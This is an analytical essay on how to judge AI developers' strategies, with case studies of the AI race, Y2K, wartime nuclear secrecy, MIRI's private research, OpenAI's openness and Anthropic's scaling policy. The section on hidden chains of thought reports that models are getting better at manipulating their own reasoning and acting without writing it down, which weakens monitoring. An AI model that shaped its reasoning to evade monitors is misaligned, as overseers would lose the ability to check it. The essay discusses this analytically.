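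This suggests that Google could have released products faster. But its research on language models was already under way before ChatGPT. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. The company demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and in April 2022 it described PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3. So ChatGPT probably sped up Google's releases a lot and its research less, at least at first.

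The shortened reviews matter more to someone worried about careless launches, while someone worried about how soon superintelligence arrives has more reason to ask whether the commercial race brought in money that later paid for larger models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't cause a sudden jump. But each year's models were much more expensive than the previous year's, so developers may have needed the investment that followed ChatGPT just to maintain that pace.

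### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argues that it should build powerful models because some safety research requires them and because a careful developer at the frontier can influence the rest of the industry. Amodei calls this influence a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a company's good safety practices to avoid looking worse.

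Anthropic's early conduct gives some support to the view that rivals might not have raced regardless. In 2023 the company said it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In an October 2023 paper, Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and two co-authors praised the delay for avoiding the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

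A developer can speed up a rival without releasing anything. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic helped to start the rush even though it held back its own product. OpenAI might have launched a chatbot within months anyway, so the episode is better evidence about the timing of one release than about the long-run pace of AI.

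Defenders of the race to the top can point to safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but the group that became METR was also promoting such policies, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so the effect on competitors may not last.

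Critics reply that a new competitor at the frontier makes everyone hurry. They often cite Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and reported to be better than GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some had understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier forward. A strong model does put pressure on rivals, but OpenAI might also have moved faster if Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, and his colleagues had stayed. If their departure delayed OpenAI by four months and competition from Anthropic later sped it up by six, the net effect of founding Anthropic was to speed OpenAI up by two months. Critics and defenders will both get the wrong answer if they count only the effect that supports their side.

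### Observations that would separate the two views

The most useful evidence to gather before entering a race is whether the rival is racing at all. Belfield suggests watching for researchers who stop publishing, and tracking computing power and government spending. One reader warned that software is probably harder to verify than missiles. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their progress, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles, because investors like to hear that a breakthrough is near.

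After entry, the question is whether the rival changed course because of the newcomer.

| Evidence | If entry sped the rival up | If the rival was already at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and chip orders | Increases approved after the rival learned of the newcomer | The same increases approved earlier |
| Launch schedules | Dates moved forward | Dates unchanged |
| Staff | People moved from other work | The same people already on the project |
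| Internal explanations | The newcomer named as a reason before the decision | Technical progress or older plans named |
| Developers unaware of the newcomer | Little change | Much the same growth as the rival's |

The last row is meant to rule out a common cause, such as cheaper chips or a published discovery that made everyone faster at once. In that case, even developers who hadn't heard of the newcomer should have sped up. This is hard to check for ChatGPT because nearly every serious AI developer had heard of it.

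Launch schedules are therefore a better test for Google. An October 2022 plan to launch a chatbot the following February would be strong evidence that ChatGPT changed little. If Google's plans at that time had no launch date, or one in 2024, ChatGPT probably brought the launch forward. Judging whether Google's research sped up too would require its plans for training its next models.

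## Harms that did not happen

Budgets and launch dates can show whether a rival sped up, but a precaution that works leaves no comparable record. If a laboratory delays a model and no disaster follows, the public can't tell from the outcome whether the delay prevented one or the model was harmless all along.

Suppose a laboratory that releases a model now has a 5% chance of causing a harm that would cost 1,000. Delaying the release costs 10 and would prevent 40% of such harms. The expected benefit of the delay is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20, which is twice its cost, so the delay is prudent. The table shows the expected results if 100 laboratories in this position all delay.

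| Laboratories | Without the delay | With the delay | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | No harm | No harm | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Harm | Harm anyway | A disaster despite the delay |
| 2 | Harm | No harm | Nothing happens |

The delay prevents harm in two cases out of 100, and nobody sees what it prevented. An auditor who adds up the visible results will find losses of 1,000 from delays and 3,000 from disasters, but no benefits, because the 2,000 in averted harm doesn't appear in them.

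If a delay lowers the rate of disasters from 5% to 3%, then 97 of every 100 delays will pass without a disaster, but the delay will have prevented one in only two of those 97 cases. A laboratory that delays and sees no harm therefore shouldn't claim credit for it. It would take about 600 similar delays for the evidence that delaying works to reach 20 to 1.

The same problem can make needless precautions look successful. If the chance of harm were 1%, the delay's benefit would be only 4 and its downside still 10, but no harm would follow 99.4% of the time. An overcautious laboratory can therefore have the same clean record as a prudent one. When OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2, it found no strong evidence of any. People who thought the delayed release had worked and people who thought it pointless could both say they had expected this.

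### Comparing places with and without the precaution

In the late 1990s, governments and companies repaired old computer programs that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of this "Y2K" work start at about $300 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated.

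The quiet New Year of 2000 in the United States and Britain can't settle whether the Y2K danger was real, because both believers and sceptics can explain it. Countries that spent much less on preparation are more informative. American officials had warned that poorly prepared countries would have the worst trouble, but Italy, Russia and South Korea did comparatively little and had few serious problems. If a believer gave such countries a 20% chance of getting through unharmed, and a sceptic gave them 90%, the result favours the sceptic by 4.5 to 1.

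But many of these countries also relied less on old software, and they could use corrected versions that suppliers had already written for other customers. A believer who had allowed for this might have given them a 50% chance, which would reduce the ratio to 1.8 to 1. Similarly, if one AI laboratory's safety research also helps its competitors, comparing the laboratory with them will make the research look useless.

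Y2K engineers could also test for failures in advance, which people making strategic bets on AI mostly can't do. They could copy a system, set the copy's clock forward to 2000 and see whether it failed. Some copies failed, so some of the repairs clearly prevented harm. Because of a date fault that was missed in a Sheffield hospital's computer, more than 150 pregnant women received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Repairing critical systems was probably worthwhile, but for many minor ones it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

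People who study deterrence, the use of threats to prevent an attack, have a harder problem, because its greatest successes never enter their data. Imagine 100 governments that each have a quarrel with a neighbour under a great power's protection. Ninety never threaten to attack. The other ten do, and the great power warns them not to. Four back down and six attack anyway. A historian working from a list of crises will report that deterrence succeeded four times in ten. But the great power may have prevented 54 wars if 50 of the 90 quiet governments would have attacked an unprotected neighbour, or four at most if none of them would have. The list of crises is the same in both cases. Political scientists have even disagreed about which crises on such lists involved a government that seriously meant to attack.

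An AI company's records of attempted misuse have the same gap. They include the people who tried to get around the safeguards, who tend to be the most determined, but leave out anyone who heard about the safeguards and didn't try.

People often misread the evidence that near misses leave. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people, including NASA staff, to evaluate a manager who had made questionable decisions about an uncrewed spacecraft. When only luck saved the mission, they rated the manager much as they did when nothing went wrong, and more highly than when the mission failed. In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on, although they had the same information about the odds as everyone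 else.

When nobody knows the odds, a lucky escape is weak evidence that the danger is small, so it can be reasonable to feel safer afterward. The rover's drivers knew the odds, so their escape gave them no reason to feel safer. In later experiments, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague found that people became more cautious if the near miss made them notice how close the damage had come. An incident report worded as "two of our three safeguards failed" is therefore likely to make people more careful than one worded as "our safeguards stopped the attack".

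### Szilard and the graphite measurement

The best historical case for secrecy comes from the wartime race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. In early 1939, soon after scientists discovered that uranium atoms can split, Leo Szilard began asking physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. He feared that a splitting atom might release enough neutrons to split others, making a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb possible.

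Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' letters and on interviews, shows that Leo Szilard nearly succeeded in persuading physicists to keep their fission research secret. His colleagues at Columbia University held back their papers, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists supported the plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would record the date and delay printing, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and they worried about losing funding to rivals who published first. They had also heard about an American press release that seemed to show the secret was already out, but it described a different, harmless experiment.

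In April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries. The effect of publishing is fairly easy to see here because the scientists' letters survive, but the effect of keeping quiet is much harder to establish.

A year later Szilard's push for secrecy succeeded. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and carbon in the form of graphite. In the spring of 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him not to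 publish it. German physicists then made their own measurement, got a much higher figure, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reexamined the German wartime reports and reached a different conclusion. The table gives the main estimates of how strongly pure carbon absorbs neutrons, in millibarns. According to one German calculation, a reactor could work only if this value was no higher than 7.8.

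| Date | Source of the estimate | Absorption by carbon (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Werner Heisenberg, from theory | 3.0 |
| April 1940 | Anderson and Fermi, unpublished | 3.0 |
| January 1941 | Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Germany | 7.5 ± 1 |
| 1942 | American repeat of the measurement | 4.9 |
| Today | Computer simulation by Park and colleagues | 3.15 |

Heisenberg had already guessed the number that Fermi agreed to hide. Bothe tested the guess and rejected it, largely because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. He had little reason to suspect boron, because a colleague's analysis of graphite had found none. Within months another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found boron in the graphite. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but rejected graphite anyway because it thought purer graphite was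 practically impossible to make.

The army may well have been right. The purest graphite comes from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, about three months before Fermi's measurement, and its steelmakers were very short of coke of any kind. Even the Americans nearly gave up on graphite. They succeeded after they found an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and got the highest wartime priority for a manufacturer to make graphite by the ton.

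This is strong evidence about the 1942 decision, but weaker about what the Germans would have done with Fermi's figure in 1940. They would have known from the start that a disappointing result meant impure graphite, and they might have spent the next year and a half looking for something better. American manufacturers had also told Szilard that removing the boron would take too much research, but he kept pressing them. German physicists could have been as persistent, though they couldn't have obtained the Pennsylvania coke. So the secrecy probably delayed Germany's understanding of graphite by a year at most, and that delay is unlikely to have deprived Germany of a reactor.

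None of this makes Pegram's decision imprudent. He couldn't have known about German coke supplies, and Fermi and Anderson lost little more than some credit by holding back one number. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning given the odds at the time.

An easily missed drawback of the secrecy is that it also kept Fermi's figure from British scientists, whose country was already at war with Germany. They too thought carbon an unlikely moderator, and Weart suggests that the figure could have changed their minds.

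Some other secrets from the same period didn't last long. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could be used to make a bomb. In July the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a very similar route to a bomb in a report to the German army. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

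### MIRI's private research

Three years after its case study of Szilard, MIRI adopted a secrecy policy of its own. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quoted OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, who thought the step useful "if only" because it would generate data about the consequences, though it has generated surprisingly little.

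Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to replace confused ideas about intelligence and alignment with clear ones, but he couldn't predict what else the clear ideas would make possible. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, he thought MIRI should share them widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but helped researchers discover the methods that can. Publishing them might then help people build dangerous systems sooner. Telling which kind of result MIRI had could take years, so he favoured long delays before publishing.

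His other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, because they didn't have to ask whether an idea was safe to share before they had worked it out. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time, and few people outside MIRI seemed to want them.

Soares thought publishing was less dangerous if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas wouldn't have time to influence how other people built it. This is nearly the reverse of the usual argument, which justifies secrecy by the fear of an imminent leap. By Soares's reasoning, AI's rapid progress since 2018 suggests, if anything, that publishing was less dangerous than he thought, so it doesn't vindicate MIRI's policy. He couldn't have been sure of this in 2018, and he said that people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would come.

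He also expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money, and he called these drawbacks substantial. But he predicted that it would still produce "a significant net speed-up" in research.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had tried to develop new foundations for AI, as an alternative to the methods used to train neural networks. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it, partly because progress was too slow. He didn't know whether the project had been carried out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that MIRI expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research.

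The project's failure is weak evidence about the predicted speed-up. Suppose that a project this ambitious had a 20% chance of success if secrecy helped and a 10% chance if secrecy hindered it. The failure then favours the critics of secrecy by 0.90 to 0.80, or about 1.1 to 1. To learn much more, MIRI would have needed to compare it with a similar project working in the open.

Outsiders can't assess how much danger the secrecy avoided either. Since MIRI couldn't get its new foundations to work, it seems unlikely that another developer could have used them to build a powerful system. The rapid progress since then has also come from neural networks, which the project was trying to do without. But research that fails to make AI safe can still contain an idea that would make AI more capable, and only someone who has read MIRI's research can say whether it contains one.

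It's equally hard to know what the world lost. There was apparently no solution to the alignment problem to share, but sharing a failed attempt can still save other people from repeating it. Soares had three possible explanations for the failure and couldn't choose between them, and outside readers might have helped him choose.

In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. For any project too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the hours spent, the general type of work and whether it was still going. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI didn't publish such lists because it wanted the freedom to try long shots without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee called a large research push, dated to 2020 and 2021, "absolutely the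 right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing.

That may well be true, since a long shot usually fails even when it was worth trying. But donors can only rely on what people who worked there say. The employee also said that MIRI's estimates of a project's chance of success seem "pretty calibrated", meaning that projects it gives a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time. MIRI could publish the estimates and results with the projects' names removed, which would let outsiders check this without revealing any research.

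### Errors nobody could correct

Keeping research secret hides the harms of secrecy as well as the benefits, whereas a product delay is visible to the customers who have to wait. If a private theory contains a mistake, and ten outside experts would each have had an independent 10% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one would have spotted it is about 65%. The researchers might lose years of work to that mistake and never learn that someone could have corrected it.

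In the German graphite research, the army sent reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found boron. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known this, and had also used the better value for carbon's neutron scattering that he adopted in 1944, he would have got 5.0 millibarns for carbon's neutron absorption, almost the same as the American figure from 1942. Correcting the mistake might not have saved the graphite reactor, because coke was scarce, but a mistake like this could have been decisive in a project with better materials.

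Secrecy may also slow allies more than rivals. A rich developer has a good chance of discovering a withheld idea on its own, while a small group of safety researchers may not have the staff to do so. In a secretive organisation, junior researchers who think their leaders are wrong can't easily ask outside experts to judge the dispute.

Both sides of the argument over secrecy rely on events that nobody observed. Defenders imagine a careless developer who would have used the idea, and critics imagine a reader who would have found the flaw. A fair estimate has to include both possibilities. Someone who counts a 5% chance of the first as a reason for secrecy should also count a 5% chance of the second as a reason against it, even though no such reader ever came forward.

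In 1940, American physicists found a way to reduce these drawbacks. Weart describes how Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Its members commented on the papers, released the harmless ones and showed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Some people outside the research could therefore still find errors in it, and historians would later have a record to judge. An AI laboratory could do the same by using outside reviewers and setting a fixed date for reconsidering each secret.

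### Records that only survivors can keep

Releasing the records later is useful only if somebody is there to read them. The worst outcome that AI safety researchers fear is human extinction, which would leave nobody to record it.

Suppose one person in 2015 gave a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone by 2026, and another gave 1%. Humanity's survival seems to favour the second person, but only by about 1.2 to 1. Some philosophers conclude that it is no evidence about how great the danger was, because anyone who checks the forecasts is bound to find that humanity has survived. Others disagree. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, all fifty marksmen in a firing squad miss the prisoner. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

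This dispute hardly matters for a single forecast, but it matters for a long record. After ten periods with the same odds, survival would favour the lower estimate by about 8 to 1 if Leslie is right that it counts as evidence, and would favour neither estimate if he is wrong.

A milder version of the problem affects companies and research groups. If a reckless practice has a 10% chance of destroying a company each year, about 59% of the companies that adopt it will still exist after five years, and all of them can say it has never caused them a disaster. The others will have closed, and their former staff may lack the money or desire to write about what went wrong. A study of only the surviving companies would make the practice look safe.

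Smaller accidents are better evidence because they leave witnesses. If people expect dozens of survivable accidents before a fatal one, and a careful search finds none, they have good reason to think the danger is still low. Like the argument about warning signs, this reasoning relies on a gradual takeoff, since in a fast takeoff the first serious accident could be fatal.

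## When the stated reason for a strategy changes

We need to know a precaution's purpose before we can judge whether it worked. A lab that withholds a model may hope to prevent misuse, stay ahead of a rival or avoid bad publicity. If nobody misuses the model but the rival catches up, the decision failed competitively but may have succeeded as a safety measure.

A claim of success is much weaker evidence for a strategy if its makers can choose the aim afterwards. Suppose a strategy could serve any of four unrelated aims. A good strategy has a 60% chance of appearing to achieve each one, and a useless strategy has a 30% chance through luck. If the makers name one aim beforehand, a good strategy is twice as likely as a useless one to appear to achieve it. If they pick the aim afterwards, a good strategy gives them at least one apparent success 97% of the time and a useless one does so 76% of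 the time, so a good strategy is only about 1.3 times as likely to appear successful. If they can keep adding aims, they will always find one that seems to have worked, and no result could count against their claim.

An AI company's reasons for a strategy should sometimes change. If it gave exactly the same reasons in 2026 as in 2016, it would have learned nothing from ten years of progress. But when the reasons do change, it is hard to tell whether the company has learned something or is rationalising, which means finding a respectable reason for something it would have done anyway.

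### Four tests

| Question | Typical of learning | Typical of rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Was the new reason on record before anyone needed it? | Old emails, memos or plans mention it | It first appears when critics attack the policy |
| What evidence prompted the change? | A dated observation that the old view had made unlikely | Facts that everyone knew when the policy began |
| Did the policy change when its reason fell away? | It changed, or its defenders had already given another reason for it | It stayed the same and acquired a new reason |
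| Was the change costly to the speaker? | The speaker lost money, influence or reputation | The speaker escaped a constraint or a criticism |

Each test can mislead. A careful organisation may write down a dozen reasons and later quote whichever one suits it, so a recorded reason counts for more if its author also said how important it was. An organisation can sensibly keep a policy that had two good reasons when only one still holds. Private documents are usually better evidence of the real reason than public ones, but the writer of a private email may still be trying to please a colleague or a donor.

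The change also has to leave the company worse off overall. Suppose breaking a promise would lose a company 2 units of goodwill, while keeping it would carry a 10% chance of a delay that loses 50 units. Breaking the promise is embarrassing, but it saves 3 units on average, so a company that cared only about money would do it too.

### OpenAI's openness

OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as an organisation that would spread AI technology widely. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders a message warning that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. The original sender was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, according to Internal Tech Emails, a website that publishes company correspondence.

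*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the full text of Sutskever's reply, to which Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever reasoned that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

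In this email, Sutskever gives a safety reason for future secrecy and a practical reason for present openness. This is nearly the reverse of what critics usually suspect, which is that OpenAI's secrecy was self-interested and its openness was idealistic.

Altman and Brockman also raised the possibility of secrecy in other early documents. In November 2015 Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for the magazine Wired, saying that OpenAI gave away its research for now but might not immediately share something dangerous. The founders were also thinking about competition. Altman had written to Musk in May 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first.

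In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed very little about how it built the model. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, because it makes no sense to open-source something as powerful as AGI. He also gave a commercial reason: "It's competitive out there" (Fortune, 2023). His admission of error is a little odd, since he had predicted seven years earlier that OpenAI would become less open. Perhaps he meant that it had waited too long to do so.

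A year later, after Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the 2016 email to show that he had agreed to less openness. The main text of its post left out the hard takeoff and the remark about recruitment. Without them, a plan for one particular danger reads like a general principle. The missing parts were easy to find, and Willison (2024) posted them the next day.

OpenAI itself weakened the reason given in the original email when it said in March 2025 that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single sudden moment, but its most capable models stayed closed. Pachocki's 2026 warning about recursive self-improvement could justify secrecy again, but it can't explain why the models stayed closed in the meantime. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman said in January 2025 that he had reconsidered openness, after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese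 developer that publishes its models.

OpenAI's defenders can say that it followed a plan from 2016 to become less open as its models became more dangerous, and that competition only added a second reason. Its critics can say that it was open when it needed recruits, closed when it had a product to protect, and interested in openness again when an open competitor embarrassed it. The early documents show that OpenAI didn't invent the safety reason later, but the critics' account explains the timing better.

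What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 could help show whether it was mainly worried about danger or about competitors. If it was mainly worried about danger, we would expect it to have withheld the technical details that would help someone build an unsafe system and published the harmless ones, even when competitors could use them. If it was mainly worried about competitors, we would expect it to have withheld anything commercially valuable, dangerous or not. Drafts of the GPT-4 technical report, with comments from the people who cut it, would probably show which concern guided the cuts.

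### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawsuit concerned a different change of rationale. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to work free of any duty to make money, and it created a for-profit company in 2019. Musk, who had donated about $44 million, argued that its leaders had hidden their intentions from him. The judge cited an entry in Brockman's private journal when she allowed the case to go to trial, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* calls that entry the most damaging evidence against OpenAI.

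Brockman wrote in an entry on 6 November 2017 that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes a longer extract and gives the company's account of the background. It says Musk had asked the two men to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff, and that they never accepted. If that is right, Brockman was doing what an honest person would do, explaining why he wouldn't make a promise he might break.

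Other lines in the entry are harder to excuse. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit "just without him". OpenAI says in its commentary that nobody lied to Musk, but it doesn't address Brockman's use of the word "correctly".

Musk's lawyers quoted that sentence without its last three words. The omission matters because hiding any plan for a for-profit is a different offence from hiding a wish to exclude Musk from it. They also quoted Musk's wish for an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" from notes of a call that September, but left out that he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a B-corp or an ordinary company. Both sides in the case trimmed documents in their own favour, so a fragment quoted by either is weak evidence until someone has read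 the rest of the page.

OpenAI has long said it needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and Brockman's journal shows that its founders were already worrying about this in 2017. He estimated that they would need up to $150 million for 2018 and recorded Musk's doubt that anyone would give them $10 billion. OpenAI therefore didn't make up the financial reason after it had changed its structure.

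It is less clear whether the founders were candid about their preference. OpenAI says they shared it with Musk and his staff, and that in January 2018 he agreed to a plan that involved a for-profit subsidiary and aimed to raise $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency. Written messages to Musk and the other donors between November 2017 and the change in 2019 would be better evidence than the journal, because they would show what the donors were told, and because a journal records passing thoughts as well as decisions.

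The verdict isn't useful evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders were honest, because it concerned only timing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury found Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. He could have missed it just as easily whether or not they had been honest, so the likelihood ratio is about one.

### Hidden chains of thought

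In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI let users see only a summary of this reasoning and explained why in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Its staff might one day monitor the full version for signs that a model was manipulating someone. That would work only if OpenAI didn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI didn't want to show users reasoning without that training. It listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring among the factors it had weighed, but it didn't rank them.

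In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training their own models on o1's reasoning, a practice called distillation. He was unhappy with the decision to hide that reasoning because developers had to pay for it but couldn't inspect it.

Two years later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hidden the chain of thought "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". In a footnote, he called preventing distillation "a secondary reason" and said that monitoring had been the bigger priority throughout.

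OpenAI gave the monitoring reason from the first day, and gave it far more space than competitive advantage. That is some evidence for Pachocki's ranking, though a company worried mainly about distillation might also have preferred to talk about safety. The ranking also appeared at a convenient time. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers had just begun to fear that the design of OpenAI's Astra model would make it harder to control. Pachocki responded that OpenAI had worked to preserve monitoring since its first reasoning models, and his essay followed within days.

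But Pachocki also admitted in the essay that OpenAI's tests show it can rely on monitoring less and less, which a purely defensive writer would probably have left out. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. OpenAI decided not to train the chain of thought to look good, and it decided not to show it to users. Monitoring depends directly on the first decision. Hiding the reasoning helps monitoring only indirectly, by avoiding customer complaints about strange or offensive reasoning that would tempt the company to train it away. Preventing distillation is a direct reason to hide the reasoning but has nothing to do with how OpenAI trains it.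 A company with either motive could therefore have launched o1 in the same way.

The two motives would lead to different policies if circumstances changed. If OpenAI gave up on monitoring because it no longer worked, the safety reason for hiding the reasoning would disappear, and if it kept hiding the reasoning anyway, it would probably be trying to stop distillation. If competitors had nothing left to gain from copying the reasoning and OpenAI still hid it, Pachocki's account would be much more credible. The design notes for o1 could settle the matter sooner. Pachocki says OpenAI understood the importance of monitoring while it was developing reasoning models, so its staff presumably discussed the trade-off in writing before the launch.

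### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

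*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew. The policy's second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also moved protection of model weights against theft by governments from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

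In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though this situation "has not yet arisen". Exceptions had made the old commitments conditional all along, so Anthropic oversimplified when it wrote that its previous policy had applied "without regard to" what other developers did. Competition was already a stated reason to relax the policy in 2023, but it applied only in an emergency, and by 2026 it had become the ordinary case.

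Anthropic (2026) also published a four-part "theory of change", its account of how the policy was supposed to make the world safer, and graded each part. The company's September 2023 announcement shows which parts it had made public at the start.

| What Anthropic hoped the policy would do | In the 2023 announcement? | Anthropic's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Push its own staff to build safeguards in time | Yes, as an incentive to solve safety problems in order to keep scaling | Worked: it built filters against weapons-related requests and activated stronger safeguards in May 2025 |
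| Start a "race to the top" among developers | Yes, by that name | Worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies, and some laws now require them |
| Create agreement about the risks as models crossed thresholds | Not spelled out | Mostly failed: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one |
| Bring in governments for safeguards that no company could manage alone | Not spelled out | Failed so far: governments moved slowly |

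Anthropic says it achieved the aims it announced in 2023 but failed at others it didn't spell out then. People who invent aims afterwards usually choose successes, so this pattern is some evidence that Anthropic did hold the unstated aims. But the failures also help the company, which puts much of the blame for them on governments and the immature science of testing, and uses them to justify dropping the pause. At least some of this thinking predates the decision to drop the pause, because the October 2024 version included a promise to lobby the US government.

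Anthropic can't take all the credit for the successes either, since others were promoting such policies at the same time.

Many outsiders had thought the policy's main purpose was to stop Anthropic itself from going too far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, collects evidence that the company's employees encouraged this belief. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing the policy's limits and hadn't said they would never change.

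Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, described the revision as learning, writing that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". This is partly convincing. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but passing didn't show that the models were dangerous. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out before the trial ended. The company could hardly have learned this without trying to apply its thresholds. However, it already knew about competition in 2023, since it had always justified its existence by the need for a careful developer at the frontier. If competition makes a pause by one company unwise, Anthropic could have worked that out before it made the promise.

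The change embarrassed Anthropic and made some people trust it less. But it also freed the company from the risk of a pause, which could have hurt its business far more, so the embarrassment is weak evidence that the company was sincere.

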